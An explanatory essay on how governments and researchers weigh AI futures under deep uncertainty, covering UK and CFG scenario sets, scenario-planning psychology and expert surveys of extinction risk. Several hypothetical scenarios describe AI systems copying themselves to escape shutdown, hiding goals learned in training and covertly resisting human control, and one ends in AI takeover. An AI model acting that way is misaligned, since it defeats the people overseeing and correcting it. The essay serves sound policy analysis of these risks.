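# Weighing contrasting scenarios for advanced AI under deep uncertainty

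## Scenarios, forecasts and deep uncertainty

People who study advanced artificial intelligence (AI) describe very different futures. In some, machines far more capable than people coexist or cooperate with them. In others, people and machines fight. In still others, AI never becomes powerful enough to threaten anyone's survival. Researchers who know the technology well disagree about which to expect. Governments and companies still have to decide now what to permit, what to prepare for and how much to spend on safety, and sensible decisions depend partly on how much weight each future deserves.

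*Superintelligence* means AI that far exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. *Alignment* means that an AI system's goals lead it to act as its developers or humanity would want.

### Scenarios and forecasts

A scenario is a coherent account of one way the future could go, with no claim that it is likely. An example is "Developers run short of electricity, and the AI systems of 2035 are hardly better than those of 2029." A forecast is a claim about how likely a specified outcome is by a specified date. "There is a 10% chance that AI progress stalls before 2030" is a forecast if "stalls" is defined. The 10% is the forecaster's credence, which is their confidence in a claim expressed as a probability.

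The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of research by more than 100 experts, uses both scenarios from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development and forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute. Its summary of where AI could stand by 2030 presents three scenarios. Progress could slow or plateau because data or energy run short, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically if AI systems begin to speed up AI research. The summary describes all three as plausible but gives no probabilities, so readers cannot tell from it whether a plateau is as likely as an acceleration. Readers can easily mistake a plausible scenario for a likely one, especially when it is detailed, even though each added detail is another thing that could turn out to be wrong.

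### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

The economist Frank Knight drew the classic distinction between risk and uncertainty in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). Under *risk*, the distribution of outcomes across a group of cases is known, either by calculation, as with dice, or from past statistics. A fire insurer cannot say which house will burn but knows roughly how many in ten thousand will. Under *uncertainty*, nobody can form such a group because the situation is too nearly unique. Superintelligence is a case of uncertainty, since there is no group of civilisations that have built it from which to estimate a survival rate.

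A later definition adds disagreement between people. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a study from the RAND research institute, describe *deep uncertainty* as a condition in which analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, one or more of these:

- the conceptual models that relate the forces shaping the future to one another
- the probability distributions for the key variables in those models
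- how to value the possible outcomes

Under this definition, a group can face deep uncertainty even if every party is quite sure of its own view, because the parties' views differ.

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) studied the sources of disagreement about existential risk from advanced AI. They used several language models to extract chains of reasoning from Lex Fridman podcast interviews recorded between 2018 and 2026, and compared optimistic and pessimistic conclusions in pairs. They then looked for root disagreements, which would remain even if the two speakers settled their other differences. Causal beliefs made up 40.1% of the roots, forecasts 25.7%, current facts 19.0% and values 11.1%. The share for values was lower than the share of value premises in the arguments would predict. For example, Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, both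 treat human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether capability will arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep up and whether people could recover from a failure.

Deep uncertainty about AI therefore comes mostly from disagreement about models and probabilities. Disagreement about values seems to play a smaller part, though the evidence is limited because it comes from public statements by guests of a single podcast, sorted by language models. People who all dread extinction can still disagree about how much present benefit to give up to avoid a small chance of it. People also disagree somewhat about which outcomes count as disasters. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne classify the ways humanity could survive AI, which they call survival stories. Kate Vredenburgh objected that a future in which humans live on at an unacceptably low level of wellbeing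 is also an important kind of risk, and they acknowledged that their definition of existential risk had left it out.

### Four futures

**Coexistence** is a future in which powerful AI systems and humans both persist but do little together, and neither destroys or rules the other. AI systems might run their own mines, factories and power stations in places where few people live, while human towns and governments carry on much as before. In a critique of Cappelen and his co-authors, Rory Svarc draws a comparison with nation-states, which often have conflicting goals but do not inevitably destroy one another. Cappelen and colleagues are sympathetic, but reply that deterrence helps to keep the peace between states, and that it requires roughly comparable power. Humans might have no means of deterring a vastly stronger AI, so coexistence with it would need some other basis.

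**Cooperation** is a future in which powerful AI systems work with or for humans, either because of their goals or because both sides gain from a bargain. AI systems might run drug trials and manage electricity grids while people supply them with chips, power and repairs. Lo and Zhao (2026) model such an exchange in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*. In their model, AI systems that share software and infrastructure can all fail together. If humans prefer to restore the systems that have benefited them, families of AI systems that help humans can grow faster over the long run without caring about anyone, even though helping uses up some of their resources in normal times.

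**Conflict** is a future in which powerful AI systems and humans each try to defeat, disable or rule the other. It might begin when an AI system copies itself onto machines outside its developer's reach to avoid a shutdown, and governments respond by cutting power and network links. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) reports Totschnig's argument that mutual vulnerability could lead to war even if both sides are well-disposed, presumably because each can hurt the other and neither can be certain that the other will hold back. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) points out that the aims of real-world agents are seldom identical and seldom completely opposed. The same goals could therefore lead to cooperation or conflict, depending on the circumstances.

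**Limited AI** is a future in which AI never gains the power needed to destroy or displace humanity. In 2060 such systems might write most software and read most medical scans, but still depend on people for everything from spare parts to new objectives. They could still do harm, for example by putting many people out of work. In the optimistic arguments that Koçak and colleagues catalogued, ten speakers relied on the claim that there is no credible near-term path to superintelligence. That claim supports limited AI only for the near term, because it doesn't rule out superintelligence later in the century.

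These four scenarios do not cover every possibility. They omit powerful AI that does what people want because people can reliably correct or stop it, whatever its goals. They also omit catastrophe through human misuse. Bengio and colleagues treat malicious use as separate from malfunctions, and a group could use AI to develop a biological weapon even if the AI had no aims of its own. A third omission is war between states. Cappelen and colleagues note that racing over AI could bring the United States and China into nuclear conflict without anyone ever developing powerful AI. That world would count as one of limited AI, but the outcome could still be terrible.

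Lempert and colleagues would not be surprised by these gaps. They write that any small number of stories about the future "is bound to be wrong", and they prefer to test policies against hundreds to millions of computer-generated scenarios. A set of four is useful for the more modest task of sorting arguments by the kind of future they support.

The future could also move from one of these scenarios to another. In Lo and Zhao's model, an AI system counts as aligned if it spends some of its resources on helping humans, whatever its goals. Natural selection among AI systems favours this behaviour only within certain limits. If humans are too inaccurate in directing their support to helpful systems, selection favours giving no help. Help also disappears if AI systems become good enough at restoring themselves, even when humans target their support perfectly. A growing AI population can have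 a similar effect because limited human support is spread across more systems. If AI can expand without human assistance, the loss of help can end in human extinction. If AI cannot restore itself, human decline also weakens AI, and under the model's assumptions AI does not drive human numbers to zero.

The model demonstrates a mechanism but does not estimate how probable it is. It does show why a claim about the future needs a date, since someone who expects cooperation in 2040 may not disagree with someone who expects catastrophe by 2200.

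### Conflict and catastrophe

Conflict refers to what AI systems and humans do to each other, while catastrophe refers to any of three outcomes for humanity. In *extinction*, no humans survive. In *near-extinction*, a small remnant survives and may or may not rebuild. In *permanent disempowerment*, humanity can never again steer its own future, though people may remain numerous and even prosperous.

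Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, use slightly different categories, placing irreversible civilisational collapse between extinction and disempowerment. They judge collapse by whether the capacity for a viable human future is gone, not by how many people have died. They also insist that each outcome needs its own argument. Humans live in many places and in very different circumstances, so arguing that AI could cause extinction requires explaining why survival and adaptation would fail everywhere. Arguing that AI could disempower humanity doesn't require this, but it does require explaining why people could never take their authority back.

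Humanity could survive a conflict. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) takes its definition of loss of control from Bengio's report. The definition covers AI systems operating outside anyone's control where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". Suppose regaining control is possible but causes extreme harm. An AI system spreads through data centres on several continents and resists removal. Governments shut down large parts of the internet for months, supply chains break and many people die. Engineers eventually remove the system, and institutions recover within a decade. This conflict is a disaster, but it is not a catastrophe in the sense above, because humans survive with their capacity to rebuild and govern themselves.

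Catastrophe could also arrive without any AI system resisting human control. Ministries, banks and courts might hand over more and more decisions because AI systems decide faster and more cheaply. After two or three generations, nobody would have the skills, information or legal power to reverse the arrangement. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes passively ceding control in its account of loss of control, alongside cases where AI systems actively undermine the measures meant to contain them. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that delegation alone is not enough for catastrophe. While people can still replace the systems and revise the rules, their loss of influence is not permanent.

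A probability of conflict is therefore a poor stand-in for a probability of catastrophe, in either direction.

### Conditional and unconditional claims

"If developers build superintelligence with present methods, catastrophe will probably follow" is a conditional claim. "Catastrophe will probably happen" is an unconditional one. The link between them is a piece of elementary probability. Write B for the event that developers build superintelligence with present methods, and C for catastrophe:

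P(C) = P(C | B) × P(B) + P(C | not B) × P(not B)

Suppose one person thinks B is 20% likely and puts the chance of catastrophe given B at 90%, so the first term is 18%. A second person thinks B is 90% likely and puts the conditional chance at 30%, which gives 27%. In this invented example, the person with the more alarming conditional claim has the lower overall expectation of disaster along this route. The last term also matters because it covers catastrophes that come about in other ways, such as through misuse of weaker systems or a war between states.

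People easily miss the condition attached to a probability. Cappelen and colleagues had to point out, in their reply to Svarc, that their probability of successful alignment assumes the development of extremely powerful AI. Their time horizon is also unusual, since they consider alignment failures over thousands of years. Readers can't tell who is more worried by comparing such a figure with a forecast for 2030.

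### Whether such futures should carry probabilities

Some people see deep uncertainty as a reason to do without numbers. Lempert and colleagues warn that a policy optimised for a best-guess forecast may fail when something unexpected happens. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) likewise argues that governments cannot plan around the single most likely outcome and have to allow for the full range of possible outcomes.

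Knight did much to separate uncertainty from known odds, but he wrote that when only a single case is at issue, the difference between measurable and unmeasurable uncertainty makes no difference to conduct. A person turns an opinion into something like "a successes in b trials" and feels about it as they would about any other probability. Knight thought that people seldom treat a case as isolated, since errors in one decision may cancel against errors in others, but he made an exception for decisions that stake a person's whole fortune or life. A decision about superintelligence looks much like that exception. If so, people who decline to state a probability still have to act on some rough sense of the odds.

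Probabilities for these scenarios are easier to state than to justify. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviewed the available tests of AI systems and found only weak support for loss-of-control scenarios, which it attributes to the immaturity of evaluation science rather than to low risk. Sceptics therefore cannot treat the result as proof of safety, nor can pessimists treat the gaps in testing as proof of danger. The main views differ on whether such futures should be given probabilities at all, and on what would justify calling one likely when there are no past cases to count.

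## The case for using several scenarios without probabilities

People who plan with scenarios mostly want to find out which of their plans would fail, and in what circumstances, rather than which future will happen. A health department, for example, can ask how well its staffing plan would work if AI did most routine office work by 2030, or if AI progress stalled in 2028, without deciding how likely either is. Supporters see this as a strength under deep uncertainty, since the people who have to agree on a plan may never agree on the odds.

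### From nuclear war to oil prices

Herman Kahn, a strategist at RAND, turned the scenario into a planning tool in the 1950s. Nobody had fought a war with hydrogen bombs, so Kahn had no past cases for estimating how one might start or end. He wrote out sequences of events that could lead from a crisis to a nuclear exchange and its aftermath, partly to make officials think through decisions they would rather avoid.

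Pierre Wack took the method into business at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell. In the early 1970s his team described futures in which oil-producing countries restricted supply and the price jumped. In late 1973 Arab producers cut their exports, and within months the price had roughly quadrupled. Wack recalled in *Scenarios: Uncharted Waters Ahead* (1985) that Shell's first attempts had been little help to managers because they only put different numbers on uncertainties everybody already recognised. The later scenarios challenged the managers' assumptions, above all the belief that supply would keep growing smoothly to meet demand.

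Wack also separated uncertain events from those already bound to happen. Once heavy rain has fallen on the upper Ganges, for example, towns downstream will flood some days later. The flood therefore belongs in every scenario, and the scenarios should differ only in what is uncertain.

### How the UK government built its first set

The Government Office for Science, which advises UK ministers and officials, built a set of AI scenarios in 2023 with help from more than 70 experts. It worked fast to have them ready for the AI Safety Summit that November. The office's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) presents the scenarios, which the team developed in four steps.

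1. The team chose five critical uncertainties, meaning factors that matter a great deal for the future of AI and are also highly uncertain. These were the capability of AI systems, who owns them and can use them, their safety, how widely people use them, and geopolitics.
2. It gave each uncertainty two plausible but extreme outcomes for 2030. Five uncertainties with two outcomes each give 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 combinations.
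3. It compared each outcome with every other and removed the combinations that were implausible or incoherent, which left 13.
4. Experts voted for the five they judged most diverse and informative, and the team wrote a full narrative for each.

The third step uses *morphological analysis*, a technique that the astronomer Fritz Zwicky developed for problems with many parts that are hard to quantify. An analyst lists the variables and the values each can take, treats every combination as a possible future, and then rules out those containing a pair of values that can't go together. For instance, if very low capability could not go with very wide use, the team would strike out 8 of the 32 combinations, because the other three variables can combine in eight ways.

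The five selected scenarios were "AI Disappoints", "AI 'Wild West'", "AI Disrupts the Workforce", "Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge" and "Unpredictable Advanced AI". All of them present government with serious problems. The Office deliberately left out largely benign futures, though it did not consider them implausible. Most of the experts it consulted thought that good outcomes would need government action, and the scenarios included no such action.

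### The five scenarios of 2026

The Office replaced the set in June 2026. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) keeps the earlier framework but adds labour displacement as a sixth uncertainty, because wide use of AI and heavy job losses don't have to go together. The Office scores every scenario from 1 to 5 on each uncertainty:

| Scenario | Capability | Distribution and access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
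|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The capability scores correspond to three trajectories. On the slowest, AI outperforms people at only a minority of cognitive tasks in 2030. In *Slow Burn*, progress slows after 2028 because computing power and good data are scarce, a market correction slows the economy, and employers give AI little autonomy. In *Open Frontier*, progress also slows, but freely downloadable models nearly catch up with the best commercial ones. Businesses, criminals and hostile states adopt them cheaply. Operators occasionally lose control of AI systems, which then gather resources and evade shutdown.

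If progress continues at its current rate, by 2030 AI will be able to do most of what a remote worker can do. In *Augmented Growth*, people stay involved in most tasks, many new jobs appear, and allied countries agree on safety standards. In *Transformation Economy*, two American companies dominate the market and firms automate whole roles. Only half of the people who lose their jobs find new ones, and most of the profits leave the UK.

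*Take-Off* is the only scenario on the fastest trajectory. In it, AI automates much of its own development, and then from 2029 the leading AI systems outperform human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The United States and China are in an arms race and neglect safety. The leading system picked up hidden goals during training, and it runs critical systems while covertly resisting human control.

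The Government Office for Science did not set out to estimate how likely its scenarios were. It also left out anything the UK government might do, so that departments could add their own policies and see what changed. Each scenario therefore describes what might happen if the government did nothing new, which the Office called implausible in the earlier edition. A probability for such a scenario would be hard to interpret, because the people reading it are about to change the conditions it depends on.

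The scenarios also overlap. The Office expects the real future to contain elements of all five, and one scenario could turn into another. Probabilities have to add up to one only when the outcomes exclude each other and cover every case. These five do neither, which is a good reason not to assign them probabilities, such as 20% for Take-Off.

The Government Office for Science also gives a weaker reason, which is that uncertainty, unlike risk, cannot be resolved by collecting more data or calculating probabilities. But between 2023 and 2026 it changed its own scenarios in response to new evidence it had gathered, so data evidently did narrow the range of futures it took seriously.

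### Testing a plan against the scenarios

The Office recommends three exercises. In *backcasting*, officials describe the future they want in 2030 and work backwards to the steps that would produce it. In *stress testing*, they run a proposed policy through all five scenarios and note where it fails. In the third, they add a shock. They might suppose, for example, that safety checks agreed between governments and leading developers don't work because nobody can test a general system on everything it might do.

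Suppose a department plans to retrain office workers as supervisors of AI systems. In Augmented Growth this goes well, because many of the new jobs involve directing or overseeing AI. In Slow Burn the retraining is less needed, since AI displaces mainly the most junior staff and creates few such jobs. In Transformation Economy, large companies run with hardly any human staff, and new work centres on manual skill, physical presence and human contact. In Take-Off the supervisors still have jobs, but they almost always approve recommendations they struggle to understand.

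This invented plan depends on AI continuing to need many competent human supervisors, an assumption the department may never have written down. Having noticed it, the department could also pay for training in care work. It could also choose a *signpost*, an observable event that it agrees in advance to treat as a reason to change the plan, perhaps a sharp fall in the number of staff that large firms assign to each AI system. The Office asks officials to think about such signposts when it tells them to work out how they would know which future they were moving towards.

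The Department of Health and Social Care has already adapted the set. It kept Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, extended them further into the future, and interviewed clinicians, regulators, academics and people from the AI sector about them. It dropped Slow Burn and Open Frontier because it assumed that AI would be highly capable. In its view, the question for health and care is how the UK deploys and governs advanced AI.

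That choice may be sensible, but it is a judgment about likelihood or importance that the original set of scenarios was meant to leave open. A hospital that signs a ten-year contract expecting AI to improve steadily has good reason to ask what happens in Slow Burn.

### The Centre for Future Generations' ten endings

In July 2025, the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, published *The future of AI*, a set of five scenarios. Each scenario moves forward in steps of a few months to a year or two and has two endings.

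- **Plateau.** AI runs out of good training data and settles into narrow uses. The slowdown leads either to cheap, widely shared tools or, after one late breakthrough, to a wave of cybercrime using open models.
- **Big AI.** A few American companies sell capable AI agents that still need human oversight. Europe either builds a competitive alternative or finds itself dependent on companies that can threaten to leave.
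- **Diplomacy.** Alarming incidents push governments to cooperate. They either solve the main safety problems and license advanced AI under a treaty, or let a shaky pause give way to renewed competition.
- **Arms race.** The United States and China pour state resources into military AI. The race ends in war or in a tense standoff between three blocs.
- **Take-off.** AI automates its own research and soon runs whole organisations. It either brings abundance or turns out to have been hiding its goals, and takes over.

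CFG used a larger version of the British method. It began with 25 parameters, kept nine that were as causally independent as possible, and turned each into a yes-or-no question. For example, the answer for automated AI research is "yes" if AI agents can speed up the whole research process at least threefold. Nine questions give 2⁹ = 512 combinations of answers. CFG looked at pairs and triplets of answers, discarded combinations that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy, and grouped the rest into about ten stories. Twenty outside experts then commented on drafts.

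CFG had assumed that a state-backed race would lead to acute conflict. Reviewers persuaded it that the two countries might instead settle into a long and wary rivalry, so it wrote a second ending for Arms race. Supporters of scenario planning hope for this kind of correction, although here it benefited CFG rather than a government testing a plan.

### Which futures the sets contain

Neither organisation sorted its scenarios into coexistence, cooperation, conflict and limited AI, so any match between the scenarios and these categories is approximate. A scenario that ends in 2030 also can't show that AI will never become powerful enough to threaten humanity.

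| Working future | Government Office for Science, 2026 | CFG, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Limited AI | Slow Burn and, for the most part, Open Frontier | Plateau and Big AI |
| Cooperation | Augmented Growth; Transformation Economy, at a high cost in jobs | The treaty ending of Diplomacy; the abundance ending of Take-off |
| Conflict | The early stages, in Take-Off | The takeover ending of Take-off |
| Coexistence | None | None |

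The aftermath of CFG's takeover comes closest to coexistence. The AI spares a network of zones about the size of North America, where people live in comfort but can never leave. By 2196 only 220 million people remain. Humans and AI both survive in this future, but the AI rules the humans, so it belongs with permanent disempowerment. Neither set includes a scenario in which people and powerful AI systems exist independently of each other. Both sets were written for officials with decisions to make this decade, and a separate machine economy may have seemed too remote.

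The British scenarios stop short of catastrophe. The Office warns in its key findings that AI could cause serious and perhaps existential harm if governments do not intervene, but in the scenarios an existential threat appears only as the most extreme possibility in the outlook for Take-Off towards 2040. In the outlook for Transformation Economy, people gradually lose power without any hostile AI, because they delegate more and more decisions, even if the systems remain secure. CFG's abundance ending is somewhat ambiguous in the same way, since people are healthy and rich, but AI systems no longer act solely in their interest and many people feel that they have lost control.

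CFG covers one future that the four categories omit, a war between states. The British set has no equivalent scenario, though Open Frontier includes conflict in East Asia and Take-Off involves a high risk of escalation.

The 2026 scenarios also leave out AI that is both vastly capable and fairly safe. In 2023, "Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge" scored 5 for capability and 4 for safety. The Office later merged it with "Unpredictable Advanced AI" because the two overlapped, and cut the safety score to 1. This was an editorial decision, made without any finding that capable and fairly safe AI had become less likely. But because the only 2026 scenario with a 5 for capability has a 1 for security, a reader could conclude that the most capable AI will be the least safe.

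### Whether choosing five is already a judgment of likelihood

Critics can fairly object that anyone who reduces 32 futures to five has judged some of them too unlikely to include. CFG, for example, ruled out an escalating race between the American and Chinese governments in a world without automated AI research, because it thought governments would probably not treat AI as so urgent without the rapid gains that such research brings. With nine yes-or-no questions, excluding that one pair of answers removes 128 of the 512 combinations.

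Other people would have kept the quarter that CFG removed. Cappelen and colleagues think that racing over AI could lead to nuclear war even if nobody ever builds powerful AI, and such a race probably falls within that quarter. CFG acknowledges that people judge plausibility differently, and says it tried to compensate through internal debate and outside review.

The British report also relies on judgments of likelihood. The Office replaced "AI Disappoints" with Slow Burn because it now thinks AI is "unlikely to conclusively disappoint". It lowered the adoption score to represent the lowest plausible level for 2030. Even the minimum capability score represents systems substantially better than those of 2026, so no scenario in the set covers complete stagnation.

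Defenders reply that judging whether a future passes a threshold of likelihood is much less demanding than giving it a probability. Someone can be confident that a future is likely enough to deserve a day's thought without knowing whether its chance is 5% or 40%. Scenario builders also choose futures for reasons unrelated to likelihood. CFG dropped futures in which powerful open models exist and nobody misuses them on a large scale, because it thought that futures with misuse would teach policymakers more. It said that it did not drop them for being unlikely.

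The reply is sound but limited. Choosing five scenarios commits the builders to thinking that each meets a rough minimum of plausibility, but not to ranking them. Readers can therefore learn very little about likelihood from the set, though they may try to anyway. Two of the five British scenarios involve a slowdown, compared with one of CFG's five. A reader who gave every scenario equal weight would put the chance of a slowdown at 40% after reading one report and 20% after reading the other, but both figures would reflect only how the builders divided up their scenarios.

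Scenario builders sometimes have information that would help readers judge how likely a scenario is. CFG gave each of its scenarios illustrative scores on RE-Bench, a test of how well AI systems do machine-learning research, where a score of 1 matches a strong reference solution. For the end of 2025, it gave Take-off, its most extreme scenario, a score of about 1.21, which was also the median prediction on the forecasting site Metaculus at the time. CFG put this in an appendix on method. It doesn't show whether Take-off's later events were likely, but it would have shown readers that the scenario's fast start was not an outlier on this measure.

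The British team could also have had experts assign probabilities to its three trajectories, in which progress slows, continues or takes off, without assigning any to its overlapping narratives. The trajectories are nearly mutually exclusive and cover nearly every case.

### What scenario exercises do to people's judgment

Imagining a future in detail tends to make it seem more likely. In *Support Theory* (1994), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler reported an experiment on causes of death in the United States. One group judged the chance that a death had a natural cause and gave an average of 58%. Another group judged natural causes separately and gave 22% for heart disease, 18% for cancer and 33% for all others. Those add up to 73%, although both groups were judging the same thing.

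Philip Tetlock, a psychologist known for studying political forecasts, looked for this effect in scenario exercises and reported the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He asked people to estimate the chances of different futures for Canada, where Quebec might secede, and for Japan. They then worked through more detailed scenarios of how those futures could come about and estimated the chances again. The details made one future after another seem more likely, until the probabilities added up to more than one, which could not be right because the futures were mutually exclusive.

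The people Tetlock called "foxes" were the most affected. Foxes draw on many ideas and generally forecast better than "hedgehogs", who explain most things through one big idea. But foxes were also more willing to engage with each story, so they gave too much credence to too many of them.

Leaving out probabilities may not avoid this problem. The Office's readers still read five vivid narratives, and their sense of how likely each one is may rise in the same way. If it does, nobody will notice, because the readers don't write down estimates that someone could easily add up and find to total 1.4 instead of one.

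Paul Schoemaker, who studied and practised scenario planning, argued in *Multiple Scenario Development* (1993) that the method deliberately uses one bias to counter another. People are usually too sure of their favourite forecast. A detailed story about a different outcome makes that outcome easier to believe, which makes them less sure of the favourite. In his experiments, people widened their ranges of estimates after considering several scenarios. The exercise might well help an overconfident minister, but an official who already takes every possibility seriously could end up worse calibrated.

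There is little direct evidence that scenario planning leads to better decisions. Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf found in *Cognitive Benefits of Scenario Planning* (2013) that it reduced the influence of framing on people's choices and improved the quality of their decisions, but they tested this in an experiment rather than by following real organisations over years. Thomas Chermack, Susan Lynham and Wendy Ruona, in *A Review of Scenario Planning Literature* (2001), found many accounts by practitioners but little research that evaluated results. The most famous of those accounts is Shell's experience in 1973, which became famous because things turned out well, while companies that prepared for shocks that never came have had less reason to write about it.

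Experience with the AI scenarios doesn't yet add much evidence. The Government Office for Science reports that departments across government have used its earlier set and that demand for it remains high. That is some evidence that officials find the exercise worthwhile, but weak evidence that it improves policy. The health department's case study explains how officials chose and revised their scenarios, but it does not identify a decision that the scenarios changed.

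### When a plan works in only some futures

In an essay for the research organisation Convergence Analysis, Corin Katzke proposes scenario planning for existential risk from AI. Katzke argues that forecasting is difficult in this field because experts disagree widely and there are no past cases to provide a base rate. Katzke therefore recommends that strategists examine how their options perform across several futures, each defined by a combination of *strategic parameters*, such as how soon transformative AI arrives and how hard alignment is.

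Parameters need to be considered together because one can change which value of another is better. Most people worried about AI would prefer highly capable systems to arrive in 20 years rather than five. But if alignment turned out to be easy, the earlier date might be better because people would get the benefits sooner.

The number of combinations also grows quickly as parameters are added. Katzke cites a study of European competition law by Hua and Belfield whose parameters allow 486 combinations, so many that the researchers examined the parameters mostly one at a time. Another study, by Kilian and colleagues, had 14 parameters and more than 15 million combinations. They surveyed experts about each parameter and used a computer to find four scenarios that captured clusters in the answers. Katzke points out that these scenarios can predict the future only as well as the experts' forecasts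 can. Scenario planners who need to narrow down a large set of combinations may therefore end up relying on the forecasts they had hoped to avoid.

Katzke suggests judging a strategy within a scenario by looking at *threat models*, which describe how a catastrophe could come about, and *theories of victory*, which describe how humanity could avoid one. A good theory of victory has to prevent catastrophe over the long term, because even a constant risk of 1% a year would mean about a 63% chance of at least one catastrophe within a century (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

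Katzke presents all this as a complement to forecasting. An ideal strategy would succeed in every scenario, and a planner who found one could adopt it without deciding how likely each scenario is. In 2023, the Government Office for Science identified a few candidates, which it called low-regret areas: reducing bias in AI models, teaching people to use AI safely, and strengthening international collaboration. It had to list harder questions separately as trade-offs, including whether to let developers release powerful models openly and whether to slow development down.

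Those harder questions are the ones where the best policy depends on the scenario. Restricting open models looks wise in Open Frontier, where criminals and hostile states exploit them, but harmful in a future like CFG's Big AI, where open models are the main alternative to a few dominant companies. Katzke accepts that when a strategy works in some scenarios and fails in others, planners will have to decide which group of scenarios is more likely.

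## The case for putting a probability on each future

A planner who cannot find a plan that works in every scenario has to favour some scenarios over others. Supporters of probabilities argue that planners do this whether or not they admit it, and that they do it better when they state their probabilities openly.

Suppose a government is considering two measures and, for simplicity, counts only the 8 billion people alive today. The first is a research programme that would remove a hundredth of the risk of extinction from AI, using money that could save 1,000 lives if spent elsewhere. The second is a long pause in AI development that would remove a tenth of the risk but cause 10 million deaths by delaying new medicines. If the chance of extinction with neither measure is p, the programme saves 0.01 × p × 8 billion lives on average, which is more than 1,000 if p is above 1 in 80,000. The pause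 saves more lives than it loses only if p is above 1.25%.

A government that accepts these invented figures, funds the programme and rejects the pause is acting as if p lies between 1 in 80,000 and 1.25%, even if no minister mentions a probability. Writing p down lets ministers see whether they disagree about the risk or about the costs.

### Words, numbers and ranges

People who avoid numbers usually use words instead. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano as seeing "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control very soon. One reader could take "meaningful" to mean 1% and another 40%, and neither would notice the difference.

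A probability makes a forecast clearer only if it comes with an outcome, a date and any conditions. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several researchers' public estimates. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50% but gave no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

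People who distrust any single figure can give a range. "Between 0.1% and 5%" rules out both near-certain safety and near-certain doom. In the example above, that range would justify the research programme but leave the pause undecided, and a minister would learn more from it than from "nobody knows". Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said that nobody knows how to estimate the risk but that 10% within a decade did not seem unreasonable, according to International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. His two statements are consistent because stating a credence doesn't mean claiming to have measured a frequency.

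Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that both scenarios and estimates are necessary. Estimates made without scenarios miss some of the routes to harm, while scenarios alone can't help anyone decide how much cost a reduction in risk is worth. The UK's National Risk Register already combines the two for threats such as pandemics and cyberattacks, placing each on a grid of likelihood and impact.

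### How researchers elicit and score credences

The simplest way to elicit someone's credence is to ask for a percentage. In a more structured exercise, organisers define the outcome and the deadline and let people practise on questions with known answers. They collect each person's estimate separately, have the group exchange reasons, and then ask again.

A forecaster is *calibrated* if events they call 20% likely happen about 20% of the time. Calibration alone is not enough. If it rains on 30% of days in a town, someone who announces a 30% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated, but their forecasts don't show which days are more likely to be rainy. Scoring rules therefore also reward forecasters for distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones. The *Brier score* for a yes-or-no event is (q − x)², where q is the stated probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it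 doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who says 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't.

This rule also rewards honesty. If someone's real credence is p and they state q, they should expect a score of

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

which is lowest when q = p. The logarithmic score, another common rule, has the same property but gives an unlimited penalty to anyone who assigns zero to something that then happens.

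Nobody can score a forecast of human extinction after the event, so organisers of forecasting tournaments have tried *reciprocal scoring*, which rewards forecasters for predicting one another's answers. They also ask about developments a few years away, so that forecasters build a record that others can check.

### What AI researchers say

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016, keeping most of its questions nearly identical. For the 2023 round, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading venues. Its main question on catastrophe asked for the probability, with no deadline, that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*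 (2026), which adapted the question for a Harvard audience, gives the AI researchers' median answer as 5% and the mean as 16.2%, from 1,321 responses. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very high figures.

According to its *FAQ*, AI Impacts also randomly assigned each person one of three versions of the question, and all three produced medians of 5% or 10%. The version that asked only about catastrophe caused by people's inability to control advanced AI had a median of 10%. That outcome is just one part of what the 5% question covered, so it can't be more likely than the whole. No individual contradicted themselves, since each person answered only one version. But the change of wording doubled the median, in the direction that Tversky and Koehler's work on causes of death would suggest.

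The fourth survey ran in December 2024, and its results came out in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, describes them. AI Impacts emailed 19,874 researchers and analysed 1,580 responses. On the same general question, the median answer was now 10% and the mean 18.3%. Across all three versions, 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

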